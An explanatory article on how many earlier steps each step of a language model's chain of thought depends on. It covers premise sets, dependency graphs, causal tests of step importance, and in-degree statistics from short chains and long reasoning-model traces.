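# How many earlier steps a chain-of-thought step depends on, and what this means for tracing a model's reasoning

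## What does it mean for one reasoning step to depend on another?

A chain of thought is the text a large language model writes before it gives its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such text in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by placing a few worked solutions before a new question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When a model had to answer straight away, it gave 27. With a worked example in the prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9.

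Those chains were a few sentences long. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to write much longer ones by default, in which the model also checks its results, switches approaches, and corrects earlier lines. The whole chain for one problem is called a *trace*. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied twenty traces, averaging 144 sentences each, on hard mathematics problems.

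A *step* is one unit of a trace, and studies divide traces differently. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, also start from sentences but split any whose clauses do different jobs. For example, "x is 17, but let me double-check" would become two steps, the result and the plan to check it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead merges an unbranched run of steps into one larger unit. So a step can be anything from a clause to a paragraph, which matters when counting steps.

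### Having access to a step and using it

The models that write these traces are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To compute the next token, a transformer uses attention, which combines information from other positions in the text, each with its own weight. In the decoder of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, each position can attend to every position up to and including itself. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. Every earlier position has a weight above zero, though it may be tiny. In this sense each token depends on all the tokens before it, as Bogdan and colleagues note, and the last sentence of a 144-sentence trace depends on the other 143.

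Saying that a step depends on everything the model had access to is true but not very informative, so "depends" needs a narrower meaning here. Someone checking line 40 of a proof looks up the lemma that line cites, perhaps glances at line 39, and ignores the rest. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that most earlier statements in a model's chain are often irrelevant to whether a given step is valid. Studies that count the relevant ones usually find one or two.

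The literature uses "depend" in two narrower senses that are easy to confuse. *Textual dependence* is a relation between lines of text. A step depends textually on the earlier steps from which a reader, or annotator, could check it, whether that reader is a person or another model. *Causal dependence* is a relation between an earlier step and the model's behaviour. A step depends causally on an earlier one if the model would have written something else without it. Establishing this requires an experiment in which someone changes, hides or removes the earlier step and observes what the model then does, because reading the text is not enough.

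### A small trace

An invented example illustrates the definitions. The question, *q*, is: "Five boxes hold 12 pens each. Someone gives away 8 pens, and 4 people share the rest equally. How many pens does each person get?" The trace has eight steps, with a mistake in the middle.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| s1 | There are 5 × 12 = 60 pens. |
| s2 | Perhaps it is 8 from each box, so 5 × 8 = 40 go. |
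| s3 | That leaves 60 − 40 = 20. |
| s4 | No, it is 8 in total. |
| s5 | So 60 − 8 = 52 are left. |
| s6 | Each person gets 52 / 4 = 13. |
| s7 | Check: 4 × 13 + 8 = 60. |
| s8 | The answer is 13. |

### Premise sets

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, turned textual dependence into a formal definition. For a step $s_i$ in a chain, the premise set $\mathcal{P}_i$ is a subset of the steps before it,

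$$\mathcal{P}_i \subseteq \{s_j : j < i\},$$

that meets two conditions. The condition of *verifiability* is that the premise set alone is enough to check the step:

$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a function that equals 1 if a reader can verify the step from the material after the bar, and 0 if not. The condition of *minimality* is that the set contains nothing to spare. Take out any one member and the step stops being verifiable:

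$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i.$$

The formula mentions only earlier steps, but the first step has no earlier step to depend on. In their instructions to annotators, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore number the question as Step 0 and allow it as a premise. Step 0 also includes general mathematical principles, such as the rules of subtraction, so annotators don't have to list them. Ling and colleagues similarly let a step use common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days, without citing a source.

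Step s5 subtracts 8 from 60, and its premise set is {*q*, s1}. The question supplies the 8 and s1 supplies the 60, which is enough to confirm that 52 pens are left. Both premises are needed, because removing either one would leave a number in the subtraction without a source. Steps s2, s3 and s4 are not in the set, although they sit between s1 and s5 and the model had access to all of them.

A reader who can multiply could work out 5 × 12 from the question and confirm s5 without looking at s1. For that reader, {*q*} is sufficient, so strict minimality excludes s1. A strong reader can verify almost anything from the question alone, since solving the problem again is also a way to check it. Mukherjee and colleagues address this in their prompt rather than in the formula, by counting an earlier step as a premise if the new step *directly* relies on information from it. Under that instruction,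 s1 remains a premise because s5 uses the number 60 from it rather than deriving it again.

A step can also have more than one necessary and sufficient subset, although the definition's wording implies exactly one. For example, a reader can confirm s8 ("the answer is 13") either from the division in s6 or from the question together with the check in s7. An annotator has to pick one, and the natural choice is s6, where the number first appears.

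A step can follow from its premise set and still be wrong. Step s3 follows from s1 and s2, since 60 − 40 is 20, but it is wrong because s2 is based on a misreading of the question. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an *accumulation error*, a step that is valid in itself but depends on at least one faulty premise.

### Drawing the trace as a graph

Once we have identified each step's premises, we can represent the trace as a *dependency graph*. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to the step that uses it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* builds this graph by going through the steps in order and selecting each step's premises from the steps before it. Every arrow therefore points from an earlier step to a later one, so the graph has no cycles and is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

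For the pens trace the arrows are:

- *q* → s1
- *q* → s2
- s1, s2 → s3
- *q*, s2 → s4
- *q*, s1 → s5
- *q*, s5 → s6
- *q*, s1, s6 → s7
- s6 → s8

The *in-degree* of a step is the number of arrows that enter it. Step s8 has in-degree 1, s3 has 2 and s7 has 3. These counts include arrows from the question, which Mukherjee and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also treat as a node. Without the question, s7 falls to 2 and s1 falls to 0. Anyone who compares in-degrees across studies has to know whether each study counts the question as a node.

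The order of the steps allows up to 36 arrows in this trace: 28 between pairs of steps and 8 from the question. The list has 14. A trace has *sparse dependence* when each step uses only a few of the many steps before it. This trace is invented, so it isn't evidence that real ones look like this.

The *supporting steps* of a conclusion are all the steps with a path of arrows leading to it. Step s1 is not a premise of s6, but it supports s6 because an arrow runs from s1 to s5 and another from s5 to s6. The written order of the steps hides these links. In the pens trace, s5 comes directly after s4, but no arrow runs from s4 to s5. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) notes that a single chain can collapse dependencies and obscure how the parts of an argument fit together.

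The arrow from s2 to s4 differs a little from the others because, on the strict definition, s4 does not need s2. A reader can confirm from the question alone that 8 pens go in total. The arrow is there because the "No" in s4 refers to s2. Lee and colleagues use 14 arrow labels to distinguish reasons like this one. An *infer* arrow links a premise to its result, while an *attack* arrow links a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, so s2 → s4 would be an attack arrow. Their graphs therefore include links from steps that are not premises in Mukherjee and colleagues' sense, and "uses an earlier step" is a broader relation there than "follows from it".

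### When the text and the model come apart

Everything so far would be the same if a pupil had written the pens trace, but causal dependence is a fact about a particular model. Wei and colleagues tested for it in whole chains by having the model write its chain after the answer instead of before. Accuracy was then about the same as with no chain, so the text did seem to contribute something when it came first. The test doesn't show which steps contributed.

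Bogdan and colleagues tested how individual sentences in a reasoning trace depend on one another. They cut the trace just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times, then used only the continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. They compared these with 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. A later sentence depends causally on the earlier one if it appears often when the earlier one is present and rarely when it has been replaced. Comparing final answers in the same way measures how much a sentence matters to the outcome.

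A step can matter a great deal on this measure without being a premise for any later step. Step s4 in the pens trace is a likely example. No arrow leaves it, and a reader can check s5, s6 and s8 without it. But if the model had not written s4, "No, it is 8 in total", it might well have carried on from s3, divided 20 by 4 and answered 5.

Bogdan and colleagues report a real case with this shape. The problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut: five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20. This is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Between sentences 6 and 12 the share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell steadily. At sentence 13 the model turned to converting the number to decimal first, and the share shot up. The later steps found that the number is 419,430 in decimal and that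 this takes 19 binary digits. One can check both of those claims without knowing why the model decided to convert anything, so sentence 13 belongs in neither premise set, and yet the model would probably have gone wrong without it. (Lee and colleagues' scheme would catch part of this, since it has an arrow from a plan to the step that carries it out.)

Conversely, a step can look like a premise on the page but hardly affect the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small random changes to the numbers in a step, prompted the model to give its final result at once, and measured how far its confidence in the original answer moved. They did this twice for each step, once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, and averaged the size of the two effects to score the step. They call steps with almost no effect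 *decorative*. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, over 30% of the steps of Kimi-K2.6, a recent open model, scored 0.005 or less. Across the models they tested, most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which an annotator would most readily mark as premises. In the pens trace, this would be like changing s6 to read 14 and finding that the model still answers 13. The arrow from s6 to s8 would remain, since it depends only on the original text.

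A low score is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the step, and Bogdan and colleagues found that this method misses the importance of sentence 13. In that sentence the model announces a conversion but hasn't done it yet, so it still gets the answer wrong if it has to answer there. A planning step could therefore score as decorative even though it affects the final answer. This is less of a concern for calculations, which changed forced answers more than any other type of sentence in Bogdan and colleagues' own test.

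Redundancy is the harder problem for this reading. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered one step at a time, by deletion and other methods, and reports that a model can still recover the correct answer from other steps even when the altered step was important. The pens trace allows this, since s5 still states that 52 pens are left. A model that detected the false 14 and divided again would give the same answer, and nearly the same score, as one that never used s6.

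## How many earlier steps does a step use in a short chain of thought, and why so few?

The earliest records of the premises each step uses come from models that answer in a few lines, without the checking and backtracking of a reasoning model. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the figures are now historical. They also cover only textual dependence.

### Chains that cite their own premises

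In 2023, Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, cite its premises as it reasoned, in a format they call *Natural Program*. For most tasks, they taught the model the format with a single worked example in the prompt. The model first copies the facts from the problem into a numbered list and adds the question as its own line. It then numbers its reasoning steps in the same sequence and starts each one with the numbers of the lines it uses, as in "#6 (by #1 #5)". Each step should cite all the lines it needs and no others. The last step also cites the question's line and gives the answer.

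Shortened, the example in their prompt for maths word problems looks like this:

| Line | Content | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | Alice gets 5 apples. | |
| #2 | Apples cost 2 dollars, and she gets 50% off. | |
| #3 | She sells 2 of the apples for 1 dollar. | |
| #4 | How much money was she out? | |
| #5 | One apple costs her 1 dollar. | #2 |
| #6 | Five apples cost her 5 dollars. | #1, #5 |
| #7 | She gets 1 dollar back. | #3 |
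| #8 | She is out 5 − 1 = 4 dollars. | #6, #7 |
| #9 | The answer to #4 is 4 dollars. | #4, #8 |

The five steps contain eight citations, and no step has more than two. Four are to lines from the question, and the other four are to earlier steps.

But Ling and colleagues wrote this example themselves, so it isn't evidence about how models reason. They don't report how many lines GPT-3.5-turbo cited in its own solutions. They assumed that a few premises are enough, built the format around that assumption, and measured how well a model checks a step when it sees only the cited lines.

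A count of citations could have been wrong anyway, because the model sometimes cites the wrong lines. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.46 inches, but it cited only the line with the difference and left out the one with the March figure. A count would therefore show one premise for a step that needs two.

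Ling and colleagues suggest that in one task, *Last Letters*, each step depends on all the previous ones. The model has to join the last letters of several words. Their own example prompt doesn't quite fit this description. For the words "Apple Is", the first step writes "e", the second extends this to "es", and the third gives "es" as the answer. The third step cites the second but not the first, because "es" already contains the first letter. With ten words, every joining step would support the final answer, but the answer would still need only the last of them as a premise. A step can therefore depend indirectly on everything before it and still have an in-degree of one or two, as long as the model keeps writing down its result so far.

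### Counting premises in ordinary chains

Most chains don't come with citations, so Mukherjee and colleagues labelled premises after a model had written its chain in the usual way. They called the dataset PERL (Premises and ERrors identification in LLMs). They took problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the harder MATH, and two training sets, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote the solutions. From each collection, Mukherjee and colleagues kept about 50 chains with a right answer and 50 with a wrong one. They then created a third group by having GPT-4o plant errors in the correct chains and adjust the later steps to match.

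OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, read the chains and listed the premises of each step. Two of the authors checked 71 samples by hand and found a discrepancy in the premises of 4, usually over an extra step. That is about 6%, but with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. If o1-preview added the extra steps, its labels slightly overstate how many earlier steps a step uses on average.

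Mukherjee and colleagues then drew each chain as a dependency graph and reported these averages:

| Property of the graph | Average per chain |
|---|---|
| Steps | 7.30 |
| Premise references | 11.27 |
| Arrows | 10.42 |
| Longest path of dependencies | 6.02 |
| Most steps side by side in one layer | 1.90 |
| Arrows divided by nodes | 1.37 |

Dividing 11.27 premise references by 7.30 steps gives about 1.5 per step. Dividing the arrows by the steps gives 1.4, close to the 1.37 in the table. The difference could arise if Mukherjee and colleagues computed the ratio for each chain before averaging.

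They don't explain why there are more references than arrows. One possible reason is that their labelling prompt identifies a premise by a step number together with a piece of text. A step that uses two facts from the question would then have two references but only one arrow, since both facts come from the same node. The rain problem has a step like this. Natural Program puts the two rainfall facts on separate lines, whereas PERL puts the whole question into Step 0.

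It is also unclear whether the 7.30 steps include Step 0. If they do, an average chain has only 6.30 written steps, and the number of references per step rises to 1.8. However, some of these references are to the question, not to earlier steps. The first step of a chain can draw only on the question, so at least one arrow per chain probably starts there. That leaves at most 9.42 arrows between written steps, or 1.3 to 1.5 per step, depending on whether the 7.30 includes Step 0. The average is between one and two on any of these readings.

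A larger discrepancy is in the number of chains. Mukherjee and colleagues describe PERL as 607 chains, made up of 203 correct, 214 wrong and 190 with planted errors. This fits their procedure, since four collections with three groups of about 50 chains each make about 600. But they give the graph averages for 1,370 graphs. These can't be the same 607 chains counted more than once, because PERL's error labels cover 3,639 steps, or about 6.0 per chain, while the graphs average 7.30. Counting Step 0 would raise PERL's average to 7.0, still below 7.30. They probably computed the averages on a larger pool of labelled chains and selected PERL from it, but they don't say so. The average of 1.5 may therefore come partly from chains that are outside the published dataset, and perhaps outside the hand check as well.

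An in-degree of 1.5 is small, but a short chain can't have a large one. Seven ordered steps allow 21 arrows between steps and 7 from the question, so a step has four possible premises on average. A graph with 10 arrows has over a third of the arrows it could have. These chains are therefore sparse only in a weak sense. An in-degree of 1.5 would be much stronger evidence of sparsity if it stayed the same in a trace of a hundred steps.

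The graphs are also close to a straight line. Their longest path covers 6.02 of 7.30 steps on average, and more than two steps rarely sit side by side. A chain of 7.30 steps would have 7.30 arrows if the first step used the question and every later step used only the one before it, and the actual graphs have about three more. Because most of a short chain lies on a single path, setting aside the steps that a conclusion doesn't depend on would save little.

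### Asking about all the premises at once, or one pair at a time

o1-preview was slow and expensive compared with ordinary models, so it matters whether a cheaper model can find the same premises. Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of asking. In the collective method, which they call *aggregative*, the model sees the question, the chain so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises in one reply. In the pairwise method, which they call *dyadic*, the model takes one earlier step at a time and decides whether it is a premise of the later one.

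They scored both against o1-preview's labels. *Recall* is the share of o1-preview's premises that the model also found, and *precision* is the share of the model's premises that o1-preview also listed. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one does no harm.

The larger models did well with the collective method. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B reached 98% recall with 81% precision, and GPT-4o reached 94% with 86%. On the harder MATH problems, precision fell more than recall, with GPT-4o at 90% recall but only 69% precision. Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the chains, had 82% recall and 51% precision on MATH, so about half of the premises it named were not on o1-preview's list.

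The comparison between the two methods covers GSM8K only. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent:

| Model and type of chain | Collective | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct answer | 89, 94 | 75, 99 |
| GPT-4o, wrong answer | 85, 95 | 68, 93 |
| GPT-4o, planted errors | 83, 95 | 67, 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, correct answer | 75, 85 | 75, 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, wrong answer | 71, 87 | 65, 71 |
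| GPT-4o-mini, planted errors | 72, 87 | 55, 54 |

The pairwise method had lower precision in every row but one. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at the mistakes and found that the model often accepted indirect premises, which are steps that the later step used only through another step.

The pens trace shows how this can happen, since s1 (60 pens) supports s6 only through s5 (52 left). A judge asked only whether s1 is a premise of s6 could reasonably say yes, because the 52 depends on the 60. But when the question is which steps together are the premises of s6, s5 is also a candidate, and s1 adds nothing because s5 already states the 52. A judge who considers one pair at a time can't tell whether a set of premises is minimal, because that depends on whether other steps in the set make this one unnecessary.

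The pairwise method has a second weakness, this time with joint premises. As Mukherjee and colleagues write it in symbols, an earlier step counts as a premise if the later step can be verified from that step alone:

$$\mathcal{P}_k = \{\, s_i \mid \mathcal{F}(s_k \mid s_i) = 1,\ i < k \,\}.$$

If this is read literally, s3 has no premises, because it subtracts the 40 in s2 from the 60 in s1 and neither number is enough on its own. The models must have applied a looser test, since GPT-4o found 99% of the premises in correct chains.

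The number of premises counted per step depends on the method used to identify them. If a model identifies a share $R$ of the listed premises, and a share $P$ of the premises it identifies are on the list, then it identifies about $R/P$ times as many premises as the list contains. For GPT-4o on correct GSM8K chains, this ratio is 1.05 with the collective method and 1.31 with the pairwise one. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH with the collective method, it is 1.6. These ratios are approximate because Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores chain by chain, but the largest would raise an in-degree of 1.5 to above 2.

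A model can also name the right number of premises for a step but pick the wrong steps. When GPT-4o-mini worked pair by pair on chains with planted errors, it named about as many premises as o1-preview, but nearly half of them were different.

The collective method also takes fewer queries. A chain of seven steps takes seven collective queries, or 28 pairwise ones if the question counts as a possible premise. For a trace of 144 sentences, the pairwise method would take over 10,000 queries.

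### Why so few premises are enough

Steps use few earlier steps partly because, as in the Last Letters example, once the model has written an intermediate result, later steps can use it without going back to the steps that produced it. Arithmetic also tends to combine two numbers at a time, so a step that performs one operation often has at most two sources.

*Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general argument at the level of words. A vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens allows about $10^{20}$ five-token sequences. GPT-3 (2020) was trained on roughly $10^{11}$ tokens, so it could not have learned a separate rule for what follows each sequence. Since such models do learn to solve problems, Yang and colleagues infer that reasoning text must be structured so that most of the context is irrelevant to most words.

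Yang and colleagues divide the words of a solution into *template* and *content*. Template words are much the same for every problem of a type. In a problem that calls for simultaneous equations, for example, the word after "we have two" is "equations" whatever the numbers are. Content words, such as the numbers, vary from problem to problem, and the model can fill them in by finding the right place in the text and copying from it. Yang and colleagues accept that some text, such as translation and chat, doesn't divide up this way.

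This makes it plausible that each word depends on few others, but it doesn't show how many earlier steps a step depends on, because a step contains many words. If each content word depends on a different earlier step, the step as a whole can depend on many, even though no single word depends on more than one.

### Steps that follow what the model has seen together

Writing out the steps helps even if each one needs only one or two premises. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes the benefit to the training data, in which closely related facts tend to appear together and more distant ones don't. The paper gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model that first writes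 "the capital of France is Paris" can use two links it has seen often in training instead of one it has rarely seen.

To prove a version of this, they consider a row of variables in which each depends only on the one before it, and a model that sees only neighbouring pairs during training. With three variables, $A$, $B$ and $C$, the model sees $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. It can still get from $A$ to $C$ by way of $B$:

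$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Their theorem applies to a model that minimises its prediction error on the data plus a term that pulls its estimates towards treating all values as equally likely. For any two variables that aren't neighbours, going through the ones in between gives a less *biased* estimate than guessing directly, meaning that the average estimate is closer to the true probability.

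For example, suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and matches the one before it with probability 0.9. If $A$ is 1, the true probability that $C$ is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The model has no data on $A$ and $C$ together, so its direct guess is 0.5. It does have data on neighbours, and its estimate for them lies between 0.5 and the true 0.9, say at 0.7. Going through $B$, it gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This is too low by 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the direct guess.

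Prystawski and colleagues also experimented with less tidy networks, each with 100 two-valued variables joined by random links. They trained small transformers on samples from these networks. Some models saw only clusters of nearby variables, and some saw nearly all the variables at once. For others, the clusters came from a different network, so the variables in a sample often had little to do with each other. The models then had to predict one variable from another that had never appeared with it in training.

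Models trained on the right clusters predicted one variable from another much better if they first generated values for variables between them. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Models trained on nearly all the variables at once gained little from intermediate variables, and those trained on the wrong clusters had no reliable links to combine. When choosing the intermediate variables itself, a model trained on the right clusters generated a set that fully accounted for the connection between the two variables in 70% of cases. It often generated many extra variables too, which had little effect on its accuracy.

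In the three-variable case, $A$ gives no further information about $C$ once $B$ is known, so the premise set of $C$ is just $B$. Prystawski and colleagues built in this pattern by choosing a row of variables, so it is not a finding. Their work supports an explanation of why a model would write steps along short, familiar links when the subject matter has them. They argue from examples, not from a measurement, that ordinary training text has this structure, and they warn that their networks are much simpler than the worlds people reason about.

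### Parity with and without the steps

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, found that the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a task depends very heavily on whether the training data includes intermediate steps. Their task was *parity*. The input is a string of $n$ bits, and the answer depends on a secret set of $k$ of them. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the set are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees strings and their answers, and has to work out which bits are in the set.

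One of their examples has five bits, with the first, second and fourth secret:

$$f(b_1,\dots,b_5) = b_1 \oplus b_2 \oplus b_4.$$

The symbol $\oplus$, called XOR, gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 the answer is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. A chain of thought for this adds one secret bit at a time:

- $c_1 = b_1 = 1$
- $c_2 = c_1 \oplus b_2 = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$
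- $c_3 = c_2 \oplus b_4 = 1 \oplus 1 = 0$

Each step after the first uses the previous step's result and one bit of the input, so it has two premises, one of which is an earlier step.

Without the chain, knowing only one or two of the secret bits doesn't help the learner predict the answer. Over all 32 possible strings, $b_1$ matches the answer in exactly 16, and so do $b_1 \oplus b_2$ and an irrelevant bit like $b_3$. The pattern appears only when the learner combines all three secret bits, so it has to search through whole sets of bits.

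With the chain, the learner can find the secret bits one at a time. The first step, $c_1$, matches $b_1$ in all 32 strings and each of the other bits in 16. The learner then finds $b_2$ by comparing $c_1$ with $c_2$, and $b_4$ by comparing $c_2$ with $c_3$. These three searches over five positions take 15 comparisons. This saves nothing in such a small case, because there are only 10 ways to choose three bits out of five. But with 100 bits, 20 of them secret, the learner needs 2,000 comparisons with the chain, while without it there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets of secret bits.

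Wen and colleagues proved a corresponding result for simplified transformers of limited size trained by gradient descent. The number of examples needed to do better than chance without the chain grows exponentially with $k$, while a one-layer model that uses the chain can reach perfect accuracy from a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$. Its attention at each step settles almost entirely on the one secret bit the step needs.

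In their experiments with standard transformers on 100 bits, training with the chain succeeded for every value of $k$ they tried, from 20 to 100. Without the chain, training exceeded their limit of ten million examples once there were four secret bits.

The difficulty without a chain comes partly from the way these models learn. Each example is a linear equation in the unknown bits, so a learner that could store the examples and solve the equations would need only about $n$ examples. The proof rules this out by limiting the model's memory and its number of passes through the data. Wen and colleagues tested models on 20 bits, 6 of them secret, and let them go through the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. Almost all the models learned the task without a chain, though with a chain five passes were enough.

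The parity result may not fully carry over to chains that a model writes for itself, because Wen and colleagues fixed the number of premises in the data in advance. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only parity and lets each token depend on exactly one token in the context besides the one just before it. The analysis shows that a transformer can learn sparse steps efficiently, but not that a model will write sparse steps, or that a step with five premises would be hard to learn.

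They also looked for sparsity in more natural text, but only indirectly. They gave Qwen2-7B, an open model from 2024, GSM8K questions followed by either the dataset's worked solution or the bare answer, and found that its attention was more concentrated with the worked solutions. This is weak evidence about how many premises a step uses, because the score takes the most concentrated position for each part of the model's attention, and a longer text has more positions to choose from. The solutions also came from the dataset, so even a better measure would not have described a chain the model wrote itself.

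Natural chains contain kinds of steps that are missing from both the parity data and the networks of variables. A single line can add up six subtotals, and the last line of a proof by cases depends on the result of every case. In the pens trace, step s7 has three premises, and s4 withdraws a claim without computing anything. Reasoning models write far more checks and corrections than appear in the short chains in PERL.

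## Does the number stay small in the long traces of reasoning models?

There are good reasons to expect the number to grow. Step 300 of a long trace has 299 earlier steps it could depend on, whereas the last step of a typical PERL chain has about six. Long traces also contain kinds of step that short chains mostly lack. A check depends on both the new result and the old one it is compared with. A correction depends on the line it corrects and on whatever shows that line to be wrong. A model that has tried four approaches may compare all four before settling on an answer, or return to a number it calculated two hundred steps earlier.

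The main evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who drew dependency graphs for over a thousand traces, most of them from reasoning models.

### What the arrows record

A premise set can't describe every step in a long reasoning trace. For example, "Let me try another approach" is neither true nor false, so no set of earlier steps can verify it. Lee and colleagues keep the rule that a step's arrows should come from a minimal and sufficient set of earlier steps, but they let an arrow also represent relations other than proof.

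They sort steps into eight types. *Reasoning* steps derive something, *planning* steps announce what comes next, and *reflection* steps comment on what came before ("This seems off"). The other five are special cases of reasoning: facts that the model recalls from training, restatements, assumptions, examples and conclusions. The question has a separate label, *context*. The 14 arrow labels fall into four groups:

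| Group | Labels | What an arrow links |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | A premise, plan or earlier statement to the step that follows from it, carries it out, repeats it or illustrates it |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | Whatever prompted a plan to that plan |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | A step to a comment on it |
| Validate | support, attack | A claim to a later one that independently agrees with it, or that contradicts it |

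The pens trace needs only a few of these. Most of its arrows are *infer* arrows, such as the ones from s1 and the question to s5. Step s2 would become two steps, because the scheme separates an assumption ("Perhaps it is 8 from each box") from its consequence ("so 5 × 8 = 40 go"). The attack arrow to s4 would then start at the assumption. Step s7 reaches 60 by a different route than s1 does, so the arrow from s1 to s7 is a *support* arrow.

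Suppose the model had also written a planning step, "Let me check that", before s7. A *verify* arrow would lead to it from s6, the result in doubt, and an *execute* arrow would lead from it to the calculation in s7. The original list of 14 arrows and 8 steps would grow to 16 arrows and 9 steps, raising the average in-degree from 1.75 to 1.78. The average changes little because planning steps add to the number of steps as well as the number of arrows.

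### The traces

Four of the authors first annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps, on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two of them annotated each trace independently and agreed closely on both labels and arrows. Models from Google's Gemini 3 family then annotated another 1,260 traces, with 247,700 steps. For the arrows, the model took one step at a time and listed the earlier steps that step uses, as in the collective method that Mukherjee and colleagues recommend.

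The 1,260 traces come from five open models that each answered the same 252 questions. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B are reasoning models, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 are not. Nearly four-fifths of the questions (198) are graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 30 are competition math problems from AIME 2024. The other 24 are debate motions from ArgKP, such as whether to prohibit flag burning, on which the model had to take a side and give reasons.

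### Longer traces, much the same in-degree

Qwen2.5-32B wrote 29.2 steps on average for a debate motion, and QwQ wrote 455.6 for an AIME problem. Lee and colleagues found that the average in-degree varied far less, staying between 1.3 and 2.0 across the combinations of model and dataset. If it had grown in proportion to length, a value of 1.3 in the shortest traces would have become about 20 in the longest.

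A graph with $n$ nodes allows $n(n-1)/2$ arrows, so the two extremes compare roughly as follows:

| | Qwen2.5-32B on ArgKP | QwQ on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 29.2 | 455.6 |
| Earlier nodes available to a step, on average | 14 | 227 |
| Possible arrows | 412 | 104,000 |
| Arrows, at an in-degree of 1.3 to 2.0 | 38 to 58 | 592 to 911 |
| Share of possible arrows | 9% to 14% | 0.6% to 0.9% |

The QwQ graphs are far sparser than those in PERL, with a share under 1% compared with over a third. The number may still grow somewhat with trace length, since the top of the range, 2.0, is about 50% higher than the bottom, 1.3, but it grows far less than the number of earlier steps available.

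The count also includes arrows for plans, comments and contradictions, so infer arrows alone would give a lower average. But the average also includes steps that derive nothing. A plan or a comment probably needs only one arrow, from whatever prompted it, and a fact recalled from training may need none. The steps that derive something may well use more premises than the average suggests. As an illustration, if half the steps in a trace derived nothing and had one arrow each, an overall average of 1.6 would mean an average of 2.2 for the rest, and an overall average of 2.0 would mean 3.

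An average can also hide a few steps with many arrows. The scheme produces some of these because it requires an arrow to each conclusion from every earlier conclusion about the same question, whether or not they agree. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 6.1 checks of a final answer per trace. If a model stated its answer once before six such checks and again after each one, the seventh conclusion would have arrows from the other six. The seven conclusions would add 21 arrows in total, which is only about 0.1 per step in a trace of 200 steps.

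Checks in the middle of the reasoning are three times as common, at 19.1 per trace. In these checks, the model flags a possible error and corrects it within the next few steps, so each one usually needs an arrow from one recent line rather than from the whole solution.

### Few arrows, but some of them long

In-degree doesn't measure distance. A step with a single premise has an in-degree of 1 whether that premise is one step back or 300.

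Many arrows are short. According to the annotation guide, execute arrows mostly link steps no more than two apart. The annotating model's instructions also said to expect most sources close to the step, which may have made it less likely to check further back. But restate, support, attack and backtrack arrows can reach much farther. A restatement's arrow starts at the earliest line with the same content, so if the model computes a number at step 20 and repeats it at step 300, the arrow spans 280 steps.

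Some arrows also cross when drawn as arcs above the text. In the pens trace, the arrow from s1 to s3 crosses the one from s2 to s4 because s2 lies inside the first arc and s4 lies outside it. Linguists often describe the structure of a written text as a tree in which no arcs cross. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 42.6% of the arrows in their dataset would have to be removed to leave such a tree.

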